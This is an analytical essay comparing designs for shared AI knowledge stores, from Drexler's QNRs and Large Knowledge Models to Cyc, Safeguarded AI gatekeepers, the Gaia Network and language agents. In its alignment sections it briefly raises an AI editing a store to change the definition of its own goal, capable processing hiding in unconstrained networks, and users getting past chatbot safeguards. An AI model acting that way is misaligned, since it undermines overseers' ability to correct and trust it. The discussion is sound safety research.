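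Developers could keep the original text and recompute every vector whenever the encoder changes, as operators of RAG systems have to do when they switch embedding models. But entries that machines wrote directly as QNRs might have no original text, so developers would have to train a network to translate the old vectors into new ones or keep using the old encoder.

McCluskey had hoped that Wikipedia could become the standard QNR store, with a neural representation added to each of its popular pages and volunteers contributing new concepts. When he looked into it, he found that adding concepts one at a time would probably give worse results than building the representations together. *QNR prospects* concludes that Wikipedia would need somewhat more central management than it usually has, and leaves open how hard it would be to standardise the space of meanings. McCluskey thought it more likely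 that a company such as Google would build a private version first, perhaps to place advertisements better, and that a handful of large companies would end up far ahead.

Drexler's later *LLMs and Beyond* offers a partial answer. It describes latent spaces as "shared and translatable" and mentions the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If the hypothesis is right, translating between two models' vectors should become easier. But a store of medical knowledge would need translations that preserved fine distinctions, such as between a daily and a weekly dose, and broad similarity between two spaces doesn't guarantee that.

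### The case for alignment

In 2022 Drexler argued that QNRs could help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He said alignment researchers should plan for stores of QNRs if AI developers were likely to build them anyway, and should consider developing them deliberately, ahead of more dangerous technology, if they were merely feasible.

Drexler expected one benefit to be interpretability, meaning that people could understand what an AI system's internal representations stand for. He thought that graphs would tend to divide knowledge into units with distinct meanings, joined by distinct relationships. At best, an entry would correspond closely to a sentence, and software could translate it into English with some loss. Other entries would not correspond to a sentence, but a person could roughly understand them from a diagram or a demonstration. In the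 worst case he considered plausible, people could identify only an entry's topic. They could tell that it was about stars and not molecules, but not what it recorded about stars.

McCluskey guessed roughly that the difficulty of finding a particular belief in a model like GPT-3 would grow in proportion to how much the model knew, while the difficulty of understanding one concept in a QNR store would grow at worst with the logarithm of the number of concepts. An increase from a million concepts to a billion would then make a concept in the store at most about 50% harder to understand, since log₂ rises from about 20 to about 30, but would make a belief in the single large model a thousand times harder to find. *QNR prospects* offers no measurements for either figure, and the comparison assumes that the store keeps its concepts separate.

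Another reader doubted this assumption, citing what they called "conservation of computation". The reader argued that an unconstrained learning system would probably represent the world in complicated ways that don't form a simple graph. If developers force it to use simple graphs with parts that people can understand, and it remains just as capable, the complicated processing must still be happening somewhere, most likely in the parts that the developers didn't constrain. In a QNR system, those parts would include the networks that write the graphs and those that act on them. The more powerful the learning process, the better it would be at finding such places. The reader still thought QNRs were useful as an approximate picture of what an AI system knows, but not as a basis for detailed guarantees or for trust.

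In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler answered that he didn't understand the phrase "conservation of computation", but that the distribution of computation, information and learning affects where knowledge ends up. He thought the objection assumed a single agent with a single search process, rather than the many specialised services of CAIS, each with enough resources for its task but not vastly more. A system that learns to drive doesn't acquire expert knowledge of quantum physics, and it could pass a hard problem to another service. He agreed that systems would need opaque networks to act skilfully and converse well. These would complement the shared store, which would hold something close to all human and machine knowledge.

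The reply is fairly convincing about facts, because a small driving system has no room for quantum physics and must store that knowledge elsewhere. It is less convincing about the networks that write and interpret the store. Those networks would have to be highly capable, and a person who read the entry on drug A would still not know how a medical system combined it with a hundred other entries to choose a treatment.

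Drexler also hoped that AI systems could learn human values from what people have written. History, fiction, court records and philosophy contain a vast number of descriptions of actions and of how other people reacted to them. Developers could train a model to predict the reactions from the actions. Given a description of a care robot that locks the front door to stop a confused patient from wandering off, the model might predict that many people would approve and others would object to the confinement. Drexler wanted such models to include disagreement and inconsistency, and to cover law and ethical principles as well as preferences. An agent could consult the model before choosing between actions.

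A system that learned about people's preferences by interacting with them might also learn to change those preferences, while a model trained on a fixed collection of text has much less opportunity to do so. Drexler acknowledged that what people write can differ from what they think, and from what they would think after more reflection. A store of their writing doesn't remove that problem, but people could at least inspect and dispute the entries.

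The benefit most closely connected with shared stores is corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it without resisting. If agents act on entries in an outside store, people can change the agents' behaviour by changing the entries, without retraining each agent or obtaining its cooperation. The correction doesn't depend on what the agent has experienced or what its training rewarded. Drexler compared this to editing a set of statements. Agents could also learn from science, history and experiments in closed environments, which he considered safer than each agent learning by trial and error in the world.

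One of Drexler's qualifications weakens this argument. He wrote that a system can rely on a store without consulting it every time, because developers can train a network on the store's contents for everyday use. But the network then has its own copy, and if someone corrects the store's entry on drug A, the network will keep using the old version until developers retrain it. People making a correction would therefore need to know which systems had copies.

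McCluskey also thought that, with a rich store available from the beginning, developers could define an AI's goal in terms of concepts the store already contained. Many writers on AI risk had assumed that a new general AI would start out too ignorant to understand a goal such as doing what people want. But he warned that an AI that could edit the store might change the definition of its own goal. Blocking edits to that one entry would not be enough, since the definition would depend on many others. He also warned that a good store would speed up learning for agents of all kinds, including dangerous ones. He thought the approach could make risky designs unnecessary but couldn't stop anyone from building them.

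### Large Knowledge Models

By 2025 both Drexler's purpose and his design had changed. His essay *Large Knowledge Models* starts from the worry that AI is changing the world faster than people can understand it through policy papers, conferences and news reports. He writes that most AI development aims at performing tasks, which does little to help people choose a good direction. He wants AI systems to gather all publicly available information, work out how it fits together, and show what people know, what they don't know and what they disagree about. For example, information about a new way to protect privacy might be scattered across cryptography, sensor design and law, so no specialist sees all of it.

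The basic unit of an LKM is a bundle, a group of embeddings that together represent a piece of knowledge. Software would find a bundle by its embedding, as in ordinary RAG, but would give the language model the bundle's vectors instead of text. Drexler calls this "latent-space RAG". This is possible in principle because a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, already converts text into vectors as its first step.

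Drexler expects two gains from leaving out the text. First, a model would not have to work out a passage's meaning again at every reading, often from a chunk cut from a longer document. Second, it would avoid the small changes in meaning that occur each time a system combines several ideas and has to express the result in the available words. Drexler compares these changes to the noise from rounding numbers. They could add up if a store were revised many times.

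He also argues that embeddings have ample room for fine distinctions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, which is typical of recent models, more than 10²⁰ vectors can fit without any two having a cosine above 0.15. The cosine between two random vectors in N dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√N, which here is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is about three times that, so it probably reflects a relationship that the network has learned. This result concerns how many meanings a space can keep apart, and the limit that Weller and colleagues proved on finding the right ones through embedding search would still apply.

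### From graphs to bundles

Graphs have a much smaller role in the new design. In 2021 a QNR was a graph by definition, but *LLMs and Beyond* makes bundles of embeddings the primary representation and mentions graph databases in a footnote as "natural complements". Drexler explains there that vector databases are poor at representing large sets of named things and the relationships between them, which graph databases do well. A knowledge graph, a store of named entities joined by labelled relations, might record which company makes drug A and which hospital ran the trials. The node for drug A could point to a bundle with a fuller account of what the drug does, and the bundle could point back to nodes in the graph as its sources.

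Drexler had prepared for this change in 2022, when he wrote that if a system can compute the connections between embeddings from the embeddings themselves, explicit links are needed only to improve performance. He also observed that a Transformer in effect works on a graph in which every item connects to every other. A model given the vectors for drug A, blood pressure and older adults may be able to work out how they relate without explicit links.

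Boleda's *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) gives another reason to think AI systems can manage without explicit graphs. Researchers have long disagreed over whether language is best represented by discrete symbols and rules or by patterns spread over many numbers. Boleda argues that deep learning models of language already combine the two. McCluskey had read Drexler's QNRs as a plan for combining the two approaches. If language models do so without such a plan, developers have less need to design a graph language for machines.

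The change makes the stored knowledge harder for people to interpret, however. Drexler's 2022 argument for interpretability depended on graphs that separated knowledge into distinct parts with distinct relationships. A person could look at the four links in the QNR for drug A and ask what each one meant, but a bundle may hold the same claim in a set of vectors with no visible links.

### Sources, updates and chains of reasoning

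LKMs rely more on provenance to make up for this. Unlike a fact in a model's weights, a bundle is a distinct object in a database, so software can attach sources to it and record how reliable they are. Software can also add or delete a bundle without changing the others or retraining a model.

Provenance becomes more important when systems add their own conclusions. Suppose bundles A and B each record a different trial of the same drug. A system reads both and writes bundle C, which concludes that the drug is safe for people with kidney disease. Another system uses C to write bundle D, a recommendation for hospitals. If a journal then retracts the trial in A, software can follow the records from A to C to D and mark C and D for review. In a language model trained on the same papers, nobody could easily find what depended on the retracted one.

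This works only if every system records what it used. Even a complete record could mislead, because a link from C to A shows that the system had A available, not that A supports the conclusion. Small errors also accumulate over long chains of reasoning. If each step is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step chain is correct throughout only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

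To guard against such errors, Drexler's refinement process would look for agreement between sources and above all for consilience, in which unrelated kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. If two independent methods are each wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. But this calculation fails if the two sources share a mistake. Drexler notes that language models from American, European and Chinese companies give similar answers to most factual questions, which he attributes to their learning about the same world. They have also learned from many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

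In *Large Knowledge Models*, Drexler predicts many competing stores, some of them private, with none dominant. He welcomes this because a mistake in one store would not become a mistake everywhere. But correcting an entry in one store would also leave copies of the error in others. His 2022 case for corrigibility pictured many agents relying on the same entries, and a single correction achieves less as the number of stores grows.

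Drexler also proposes that an LKM should record what people claim to know, with the origin of each claim, the evidence for it and the objections to it, so the store would not have to decide what is true. It could include flat-Earth theories alongside the science of measuring the Earth's shape, which has a far larger and more detailed body of evidence, and Drexler expects a fair record of both to favour the truth. This example is easy because the evidence is so lopsided. For a new drug with two small trials and a large advertising campaign, the volume of material could favour the wrong conclusion, and the result would depend on how well the system judged the quality of its sources.

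Drexler estimates that converting the world's text into vectors would take roughly as much computation as training a large language model, which several companies can already afford. Most of the work of comparing and combining entries could wait until someone asked a question that needed it. He also expects copyright law to treat such a store much like a search index or a review article, though he offers this as a parallel, not as settled law.

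People would normally read an LKM through a language model that turned its bundles into sentences, so they would depend on the model to describe the bundles correctly. Any mistake or bias in its reading would reach everyone who used it. Drexler was cautious about a similar arrangement, in which AI systems send messages to each other. He thought it reasonable to expect that other systems could learn to explain those messages to people, in words or in vectors, but added that "it seems unwise to rely on it". A store could reduce people's dependence on the language model by keeping the original text beside each bundle, so people could at least check the entries that came directly from documents. Conclusions that machines had written as vectors would have no original to check against, only the records of what they came from.

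## The case for stores that people can read and check

Some researchers think a shared store should hold only entries that people can read or software can verify. They consider vectors the wrong format for the main entries because people can't spot mistakes in entries they can't read. The idea is much older than Drexler's proposals and takes several forms. Cyc is a large collection of common-sense knowledge that its staff wrote in formal logic. Guaranteed safe AI would test AI systems against an explicit mathematical model of the world. The Gaia Network is a proposed web of statistical models. Language agents are AI agents that record their beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences.

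| | What an entry might contain | Who writes it | Who checks it | What a system may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | "People love their children", in logic | Trained staff at one company | The same staff, helped by software that flags contradictions | Deduce new statements from it |
| Guaranteed safe AI | How a power grid responds when a line fails | Domain experts and AI systems | Human auditors, while software checks proofs | Test a plan or another AI system against it |
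| Gaia Network | How much a new type of maize raises yields | Anyone who hosts a model | Each user, who decides how far to trust each source | Start its own estimate from it, or compare plans |
| Language agents | "I am planning a party for Valentine's Day" | The agent | Anyone who opens the agent's memory | Look it up when deciding what to do next |

### Common sense written in logic

Cycorp and its predecessors have worked on Cyc since the 1980s. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Doug Lenat, who led the project, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, explain what language models could learn from it. They argue that where mistakes have serious consequences, an AI system should be able to trace any answer back to its basic premises and give the source of each one. The chatbots of 2023 couldn't do this. When a doctor asked ChatGPT for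 the source of a medical answer, it cited a real journal and real authors, but the article didn't exist.

In Cyc, the entry for "people love their children" looks roughly like this:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies", so the rule covers every human parent and each of their children. Logic can also distinguish meanings that English expresses with the same grammar. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same structure, but all Swedes share one king and they don't all share one mother. Cyc's developers began with a simpler format, similar to a knowledge graph, but gave it up because they wanted to record anything people say to each other, including what one government hopes another will believe.

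Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc-style reasoning works with a small example. Someone sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Six rules of thumb are enough to answer:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves their daughter.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people who see an event know who did what, so this person knows that their daughter has accomplished something significant.
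3. People are happy to learn that someone they love has done something significant, so this person is happy.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

The software reaches this answer by assuming that the person is not smiling and using unification to combine rules until it finds a contradiction. Most of the rules have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. When arguments conflict, Cyc generally prefers the more specific one, so an entry about gym teachers overrides one about teachers in general. Anyone who doubts the answer can check the steps to find the rule they disagree with.

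The intermediate steps can also be useful in themselves. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious, and looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. A chain leading from a mutation to early osteoporosis might also imply slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could then look for in the patients' records.

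Building Cyc was slow because people rarely write common sense down. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" means the horse's, since barns don't have heads. Cycorp's staff read random texts to find such assumptions, wrote them in logic and made them as general as they could, for example by changing "horses have heads" to "animals have heads". They also checked each rule by hand and assigned it to the right context, so that "Jedi exist" is true in *Star Wars* but not in the real world.

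A good general rule saves a lot of work. Cyc uses one rule about biological classification to establish that mice aren't moose, and the same for every other pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. Stating each pair separately would take about 50 million entries. Even so, people spent about 2,000 person-years writing Cyc's tens of millions of entries by hand, or roughly 50 people working for 40 years, and larger teams generally got less done.

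Reasoning over the entries was slow too. Cyc's general theorem prover failed to finish in time on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised methods, each fast on one kind of problem.

The main objection to Cyc is that people can't write enough knowledge by hand. Lenat and Marcus accept that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adds that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, possibly because it is a closed system. Outsiders can't correct entries in a shared store if they aren't allowed to see them, however readable the format is.

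Lenat and Marcus reply that language models could draft the entries, and Cyc would then test whether it could already prove or disprove each one. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, its formula wrongly represented the date as doing the touching. AI systems have since become much better at writing formal languages, so the effort of drafting entries is a weaker objection than it was, but checking them is still difficult. Cyc can catch a draft that contradicts what it already contains, but a false entry on a subject Cyc doesn't cover would get through unless a person noticed.

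### A world model for proving that AI is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want explicit knowledge for a different reason. They would use it to predict the effects of an AI system's actions before anyone relies on the system. They argue that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

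Their alternative has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model might cover power lines, weather and demand. The specification might require the yearly chance of a hospital losing power to stay below one in 10,000, and the verifier would try to prove that the system meets that limit.

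The proof is worth little if the world model is wrong, so people need to be able to inspect the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, and they place a trained simulator that nobody can interpret near the bottom, well below a causal model that experts have fully audited. Engineers already write such causal models by hand for aircraft controllers. For something as complicated as an economy, language models could write them as programs for experts to audit.

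Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, rules out neural networks for this job and argues that the world model must be symbolic AI or ordinary software. Worden describes a program that multiplies numbers by looking up answers in a vast table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that it gets those 120 answers right. By contrast, we trust a pocket calculator because we understand its method and can prove that it works for any two numbers. Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table because the only full explanation of its behaviour is a list of billions of weights.

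This is a little too strong. If 3,000 random multiplications all come out right, probably fewer than one in a thousand entries are wrong, because otherwise the chance of a perfect run would be at most about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But random tests could easily miss a rare error that an attacker might look for. Worden's example is also a problem for readable stores. Each line of the table, such as 12 × 7 = 84, is readable, but we still shouldn't trust the table as a whole. With millions of entries, people need general rules that cover many cases, or software to check every line.

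Many critics would say that the world is too complex for any such model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. It is valid, but it soon becomes too weak to be useful in long tasks.

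Proponents of auditable models also argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. However, its predictions could come from weights that nobody can read, which wouldn't give people a model they could audit. The proponents' best reply is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a written model lets people see those assumptions.

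People are the hardest part of the world to model, but Worden insists that a world model has to include social life, because AI can do harm there as easily as in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and very accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. A self-driving car would then have to be safe even if any pedestrian could step into the road at any moment, so it might hardly move.

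### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would keep an AI agent within limits that people had agreed on. AI assistants and domain experts would write the world model together, teams of people would audit it, and software would track every change, as it does for computer code. The parts of the model would also connect, so if a model of an epidemic included a lockdown, for example, a model of the power grid could use that to predict demand.

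Dalrymple thought the pioneers of symbolic AI were wrong to expect that people could decide in advance what kinds of things the world contains. The programme would instead develop a general mathematical framework in which experts and AI systems could define new kinds of models as needed.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million to its software tools and is due to end in late 2027.

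One proposed tool is a store designed mainly for AI agents. Each agent would work on its own copy, and software would merge the copies while keeping a record of both failed and successful attempts. The store could require each new entry to come with a proof that software had checked. Any theorem in the store would then be true, provided that the checker worked and the axioms were right. People would not have to read the proofs, but they would have to examine the specifications and assumptions very carefully, because even a flawless proof about a power grid is no use if it assumes the wrong figure for winter demand.

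According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because a program's code is already a formal object, and a model of it can match it more closely. There is good evidence that the approach works there, since formally verified software in an earlier US military research programme withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

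Success in cybersecurity would show that AI agents can fill a large store with verified entries. It would be much weaker evidence that people and AI systems can write an adequate model of an epidemic or an economy, which was the more ambitious part of the 2024 plan. Some earlier work on physical systems continues, including a project on medicine supply chains.

### A web of competing models

*Gaia Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an earlier version of Dalrymple's plan would require new institutions and too much formal work at the start. It proposes a system like the World Wide Web, with statistical models in place of pages. Each model would describe a particular thing, such as one farm or all farms, and anyone could host one. Rival models would compete, and users would choose the ones that predicted best, whereas Wikipedia's goal is a single agreed account of each subject.

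A second post, also called *Gaia Network*, follows an imaginary plant geneticist testing a new strain of maize. The geneticist labels each quantity in a model, such as average yield, with a standard definition. Software then finds other studies' estimates of the same quantity and combines them into a weighted average, which the geneticist's model uses as its starting point. When the geneticist publishes the new results, the other models are updated, but the raw data stays private.

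Each user decides how much weight to give each source. Suppose one study finds that the strain raises yields by 10% and another finds 20%. A user who gives the first study three times as much weight gets 12.5%, while a user who weights them equally gets 15%. The authors expect these answers to converge as people learn which sources are reliable. An AI system could then query the network about the likely effects of a risky action, so the network could serve as a gatekeeper.

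People could publish bad models, by mistake or on purpose. The authors reply that nobody could overwrite earlier entries, so users could always go back to them and give a source less weight. They also expect exposure to errors to make the network more robust, much as infections strengthen an immune system. But this works only if users can recognise the errors. The models for deciding whom to trust would be part of the same network, so someone could corrupt them too, and the authors hadn't yet designed a way to detect collusion. Because the data stay private, other people can read an estimate but can't check how the researcher arrived at it.

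A commenter on the first post couldn't think of even a made-up case where someone building an AI tool would need the network. One author answered with a real case. Farmers who sell carbon credits need to show buyers why a model assumed a certain amount of carbon in the soil, and closed systems can't give them a verifiable explanation. The authors' company built a prototype for such projects in 2023, with partners including a conservation group in Colombia, and reported that its users wanted a full product. But the prototype left out the trust models, so it couldn't test the claim that the network would filter out errors.

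In a discussion of *Gaia Network* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a co-author conceded that both Gaia and Dalrymple's plan depended on AI doing at least 99% of the technical work of converting existing science into formal models. That is a much smaller obstacle in 2026 than it was then. But people would still have to audit the models, and they will have more to audit if AI writes them faster.

### Agents that write down their beliefs

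Ordinary language is the easiest format for people to check. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend its use. A language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences outside the language model. Software repeatedly gives the model the relevant sentences and prompts it to choose what to do next and what to record.

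In a 2023 experiment, Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed 25 such agents in a small simulated town. One agent planned a Valentine's Day party at a café and invited others, which stored the invitation in memory and passed it on. A researcher could open an agent's memory and read why it was going to the café. Each agent had its own memory, but several agents could read a shared one just as well.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design makes alignment easier. Developers can state a goal in English without turning it into a numerical reward, and people can predict what an agent will do from its written beliefs and goals, as they do with each other.

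English is too vague for the kind of proof that Safeguarded AI requires, and the neural network that reads the sentences could act on something in its weights that appears nowhere in the agent's memory. A defender could point out that human brains are opaque too, and we still understand each other fairly well by talking about beliefs and desires. That comparison holds only if the written sentences guide what the agent does, which developers can test by editing them. If they move a party from Friday to Saturday in an agent's memory and the agent still turns up on Friday, the written plan didn't guide it.

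## The case for keeping knowledge inside a general model

The rival view is that most knowledge should stay in the weights of a few general models, which would use a store mainly for recent, private or obscure facts. One argument is that training is expensive, so it makes sense to do it once and use the result for everything. The other is that a system may need to know a subject well to search it well.

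### One expensive model, many cheap uses

In a 2023 update to Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that training a separate model from scratch for each task is extremely wasteful if a model needs 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training to become good enough. He had understood CAIS to mean that developers would work this way, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, which might make sense with the tiny training budgets of 2018. Developers can instead train one foundation model on a broad range of data, then adapt it to each task by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

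Barnett illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. A general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The cost of automating n tasks, in billions of dollars, is then:

separate models: 1,000 × n

one general model: 999 + n

The two cost the same for one task. For 100 tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion and the general model costs about $1.1 trillion.

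Barnett concluded that automation could arrive quite suddenly, because the money spent automating the first task would cover most of the expense of automating the others. He also expected only a few companies to supply the best foundation models, since few could afford to train them. A flaw in one model might then spread to products throughout the economy, although a handful of developers would also be easier to control. He still expected some specialisation, because large models cost more to run. A translation company might compress its model heavily, while a company automating the work of a chief executive would want to keep its model as general as possible.

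The savings from training one general model are a strong argument against training a thousand models that each learn the same things, but a weaker one against a shared store, which also spreads the cost of collecting knowledge over every system that reads it. A store can't supply the ability to read, reason and plan, so each system needs that ability in its weights, and training it once costs least. Whether facts such as birth dates and boiling points should be in the weights too depends on how easily developers can separate facts from ability.

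Some readers thought Barnett had misunderstood CAIS. One pointed out that Drexler's report had a section on systems with broad knowledge and narrow jobs. Barnett replied that his point was about the cost of training from scratch, not how much each system would know. Another remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine all the services running on one floor of Google DeepMind's building. Barnett agreed that CAIS allowed for this and called his argument an update, not a contradiction.

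### Do copies of one model count as many services?

Barnett gave Drexler credit for predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter disagreed, arguing that there were only a handful of AIs in the sense that mattered, because the copies of ChatGPT have the same memories and nearly the same values, and an upgrade reaches all of them. Drexler had described services that people could combine like the products of different businesses, but the commenter said the world had ended up with three big labs and three big models.

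Barnett answered that GPT-4 was just the kind of bounded service Drexler had described, because it didn't pursue long-term goals or coordinate with its copies, and its values varied somewhat with the prompt. He added that general models could still divide up work, as human assistants with general skills do. The two didn't reach agreement, but they discussed betting on what would happen.

They were partly counting different things. A copy that translates contracts and a copy that writes software are two services because they do separate jobs, but they have the same knowledge. If the weights contain a wrong boiling point, both copies will probably give it, and using one to check the other may not reveal the mistake. Another commenter noted that redundancy protects against failures only if the failures are sufficiently independent. A wrong entry in a shared store would spread the same way, though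 it would be easier to correct.

### Knowing what to look up

A store can only respond to the queries it receives, so the system using it has to work out what to look up. Suppose a man tells a medical chatbot that his legs ache. He mentions that he takes simvastatin for his cholesterol, has joined a gym and now drinks grapefruit juice every morning. Grapefruit juice slows the breakdown of simvastatin, and too much of the drug in the blood can damage muscle. The store has an entry about this, but a system that knew no pharmacology would have no reason to look up the juice. It would probably search for "sore legs after exercise", find several good entries and tell him to rest.

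Searching every combination becomes less practical as the number of items grows. Ten details in a message make 45 pairs, which software could easily check. A store with a million entries contains about 500 billion pairs, so a system looking for new connections needs a way to judge which pairs are promising. An expert can ignore nearly all of them, and a general model that has learned about both subjects may be able to do the same.

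Knowledge inside a model helps it judge what it finds. If a page gives the daily dose of simvastatin as 400 mg, a model that has learned the typical dose is 10 to 40 mg can suspect that the page has an extra zero. A model without that knowledge would have to find other pages to compare, then decide which to trust.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems get better results when they learn to choose what data to use and how to use external memories, databases and the internet. For example, an image classifier that can search Google Images for the most informative pictures should learn more than one that receives random pictures. This is a good reason to have a capable model do the searching, but not a reason to avoid external stores, because a capable model would also get more out of them.

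Asking good questions may not require many facts, either. To help the man with sore legs, a system only needs to know that foods can interact with drugs. It could then look up simvastatin's interactions and find grapefruit on the list. Drexler relies on this distinction in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), writing that a model coordinating other systems needs "wisdom about what to ask or request, not encyclopedic knowledge".

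### What models can recall without searching

Closed-book tests measure the knowledge stored in a model's parameters by posing factual questions with search turned off. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 short questions about obscure facts, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered about 55% correctly. With tools such as search, performance was nearly perfect. In December that year, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a closed-book score of 72.1% for its newer Gemini 3 Pro.

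*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on economically important subjects. When the test came out, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. In a late 2026 ranking by the company, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 68%. The test's main index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Fable 5.1 scored 46 on it, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index score, 54.

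Search helps less when a question takes several steps. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) made some questions harder by replacing a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for "John Lennon". Gemini models of the time answered 30% of these questions correctly without search and 38% with it. Later models did much better on the finished search test, which includes these and other difficult questions, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 83.8%.

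All of these scores probably understate what models can recall in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that models tend to get wrong. For their closed-book test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. The same models also took the search test, which had different questions:

| Model | Correct without search | Correct on the search test |
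|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between scores for searching and for recalling obscure facts is only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. We would expect a higher correlation if good searching depended on recalling many such facts. However, the four best searchers were among the five models with the best recall.

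GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, scored 40 points lower than GPT-5 without search but only 10 points lower on the search test. It also declined to answer about two-thirds of the closed-book questions, which lowered its score but is useful in a model that can look things up. *AA-Omniscience* suggests using models with less knowledge and few false answers for such work, because they can identify when they need an outside tool. This supports Drexler's view that a system can search well without encyclopedic knowledge. However, GPT-5 mini still has broad general training, and these tests included no model without it.

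Models also store many facts that they fail to recall. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in a context like the original article, and as recalled if the model could answer differently worded questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models reasoned before answering, the share they couldn't recall fell to 11–12%.

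These results weaken the case for using a store to supply well-known facts, since more reasoning can often recover them from the weights. Questions that reversed a fact ("Who wrote this book?" instead of "What did this author write?") were harder to answer from memory, but no harder as multiple-choice questions, so a retrieved passage might help a model recognise a fact that it couldn't recall unaided. But Wikipedia is a major source of training data, whereas a company's private records may not be in the training data at all, in which case reasoning can't recover them.

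### Drexler's replies

Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but in his 2023 retrospective he conceded that one general technology, the language model, could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought language models had significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complex than a collection of services. In his view, general ability makes it easier to provide focused services, because developers can adapt one model with fine-tuning or a prompt. He still expected the best systems to combine several models, even for work that involved only language.

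By 2025 he had an economic argument of his own. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by more and more specialised branches. Training cost grows with both the number of parameters (weights) and the amount of training text, and developers usually increase the two together:

training cost ∝ parameters × training tokens ∝ parameters²

The computation needed for one model with 500 billion parameters would be enough for 100 models with 50 billion each. Together, the smaller models would have ten times as many parameters as the large one.

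But the smaller models would duplicate some knowledge. If, as a rough illustration, the general core takes up 40 billion parameters and every model needs a copy, each small model has 10 billion left for its speciality. That makes 1,000 billion across all 100, while the large model has 460 billion left. If the core takes up 48 billion, the small models have only 200 billion left in total and the large model has 452 billion. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the core being fairly small, and he gives no measurement of its size.

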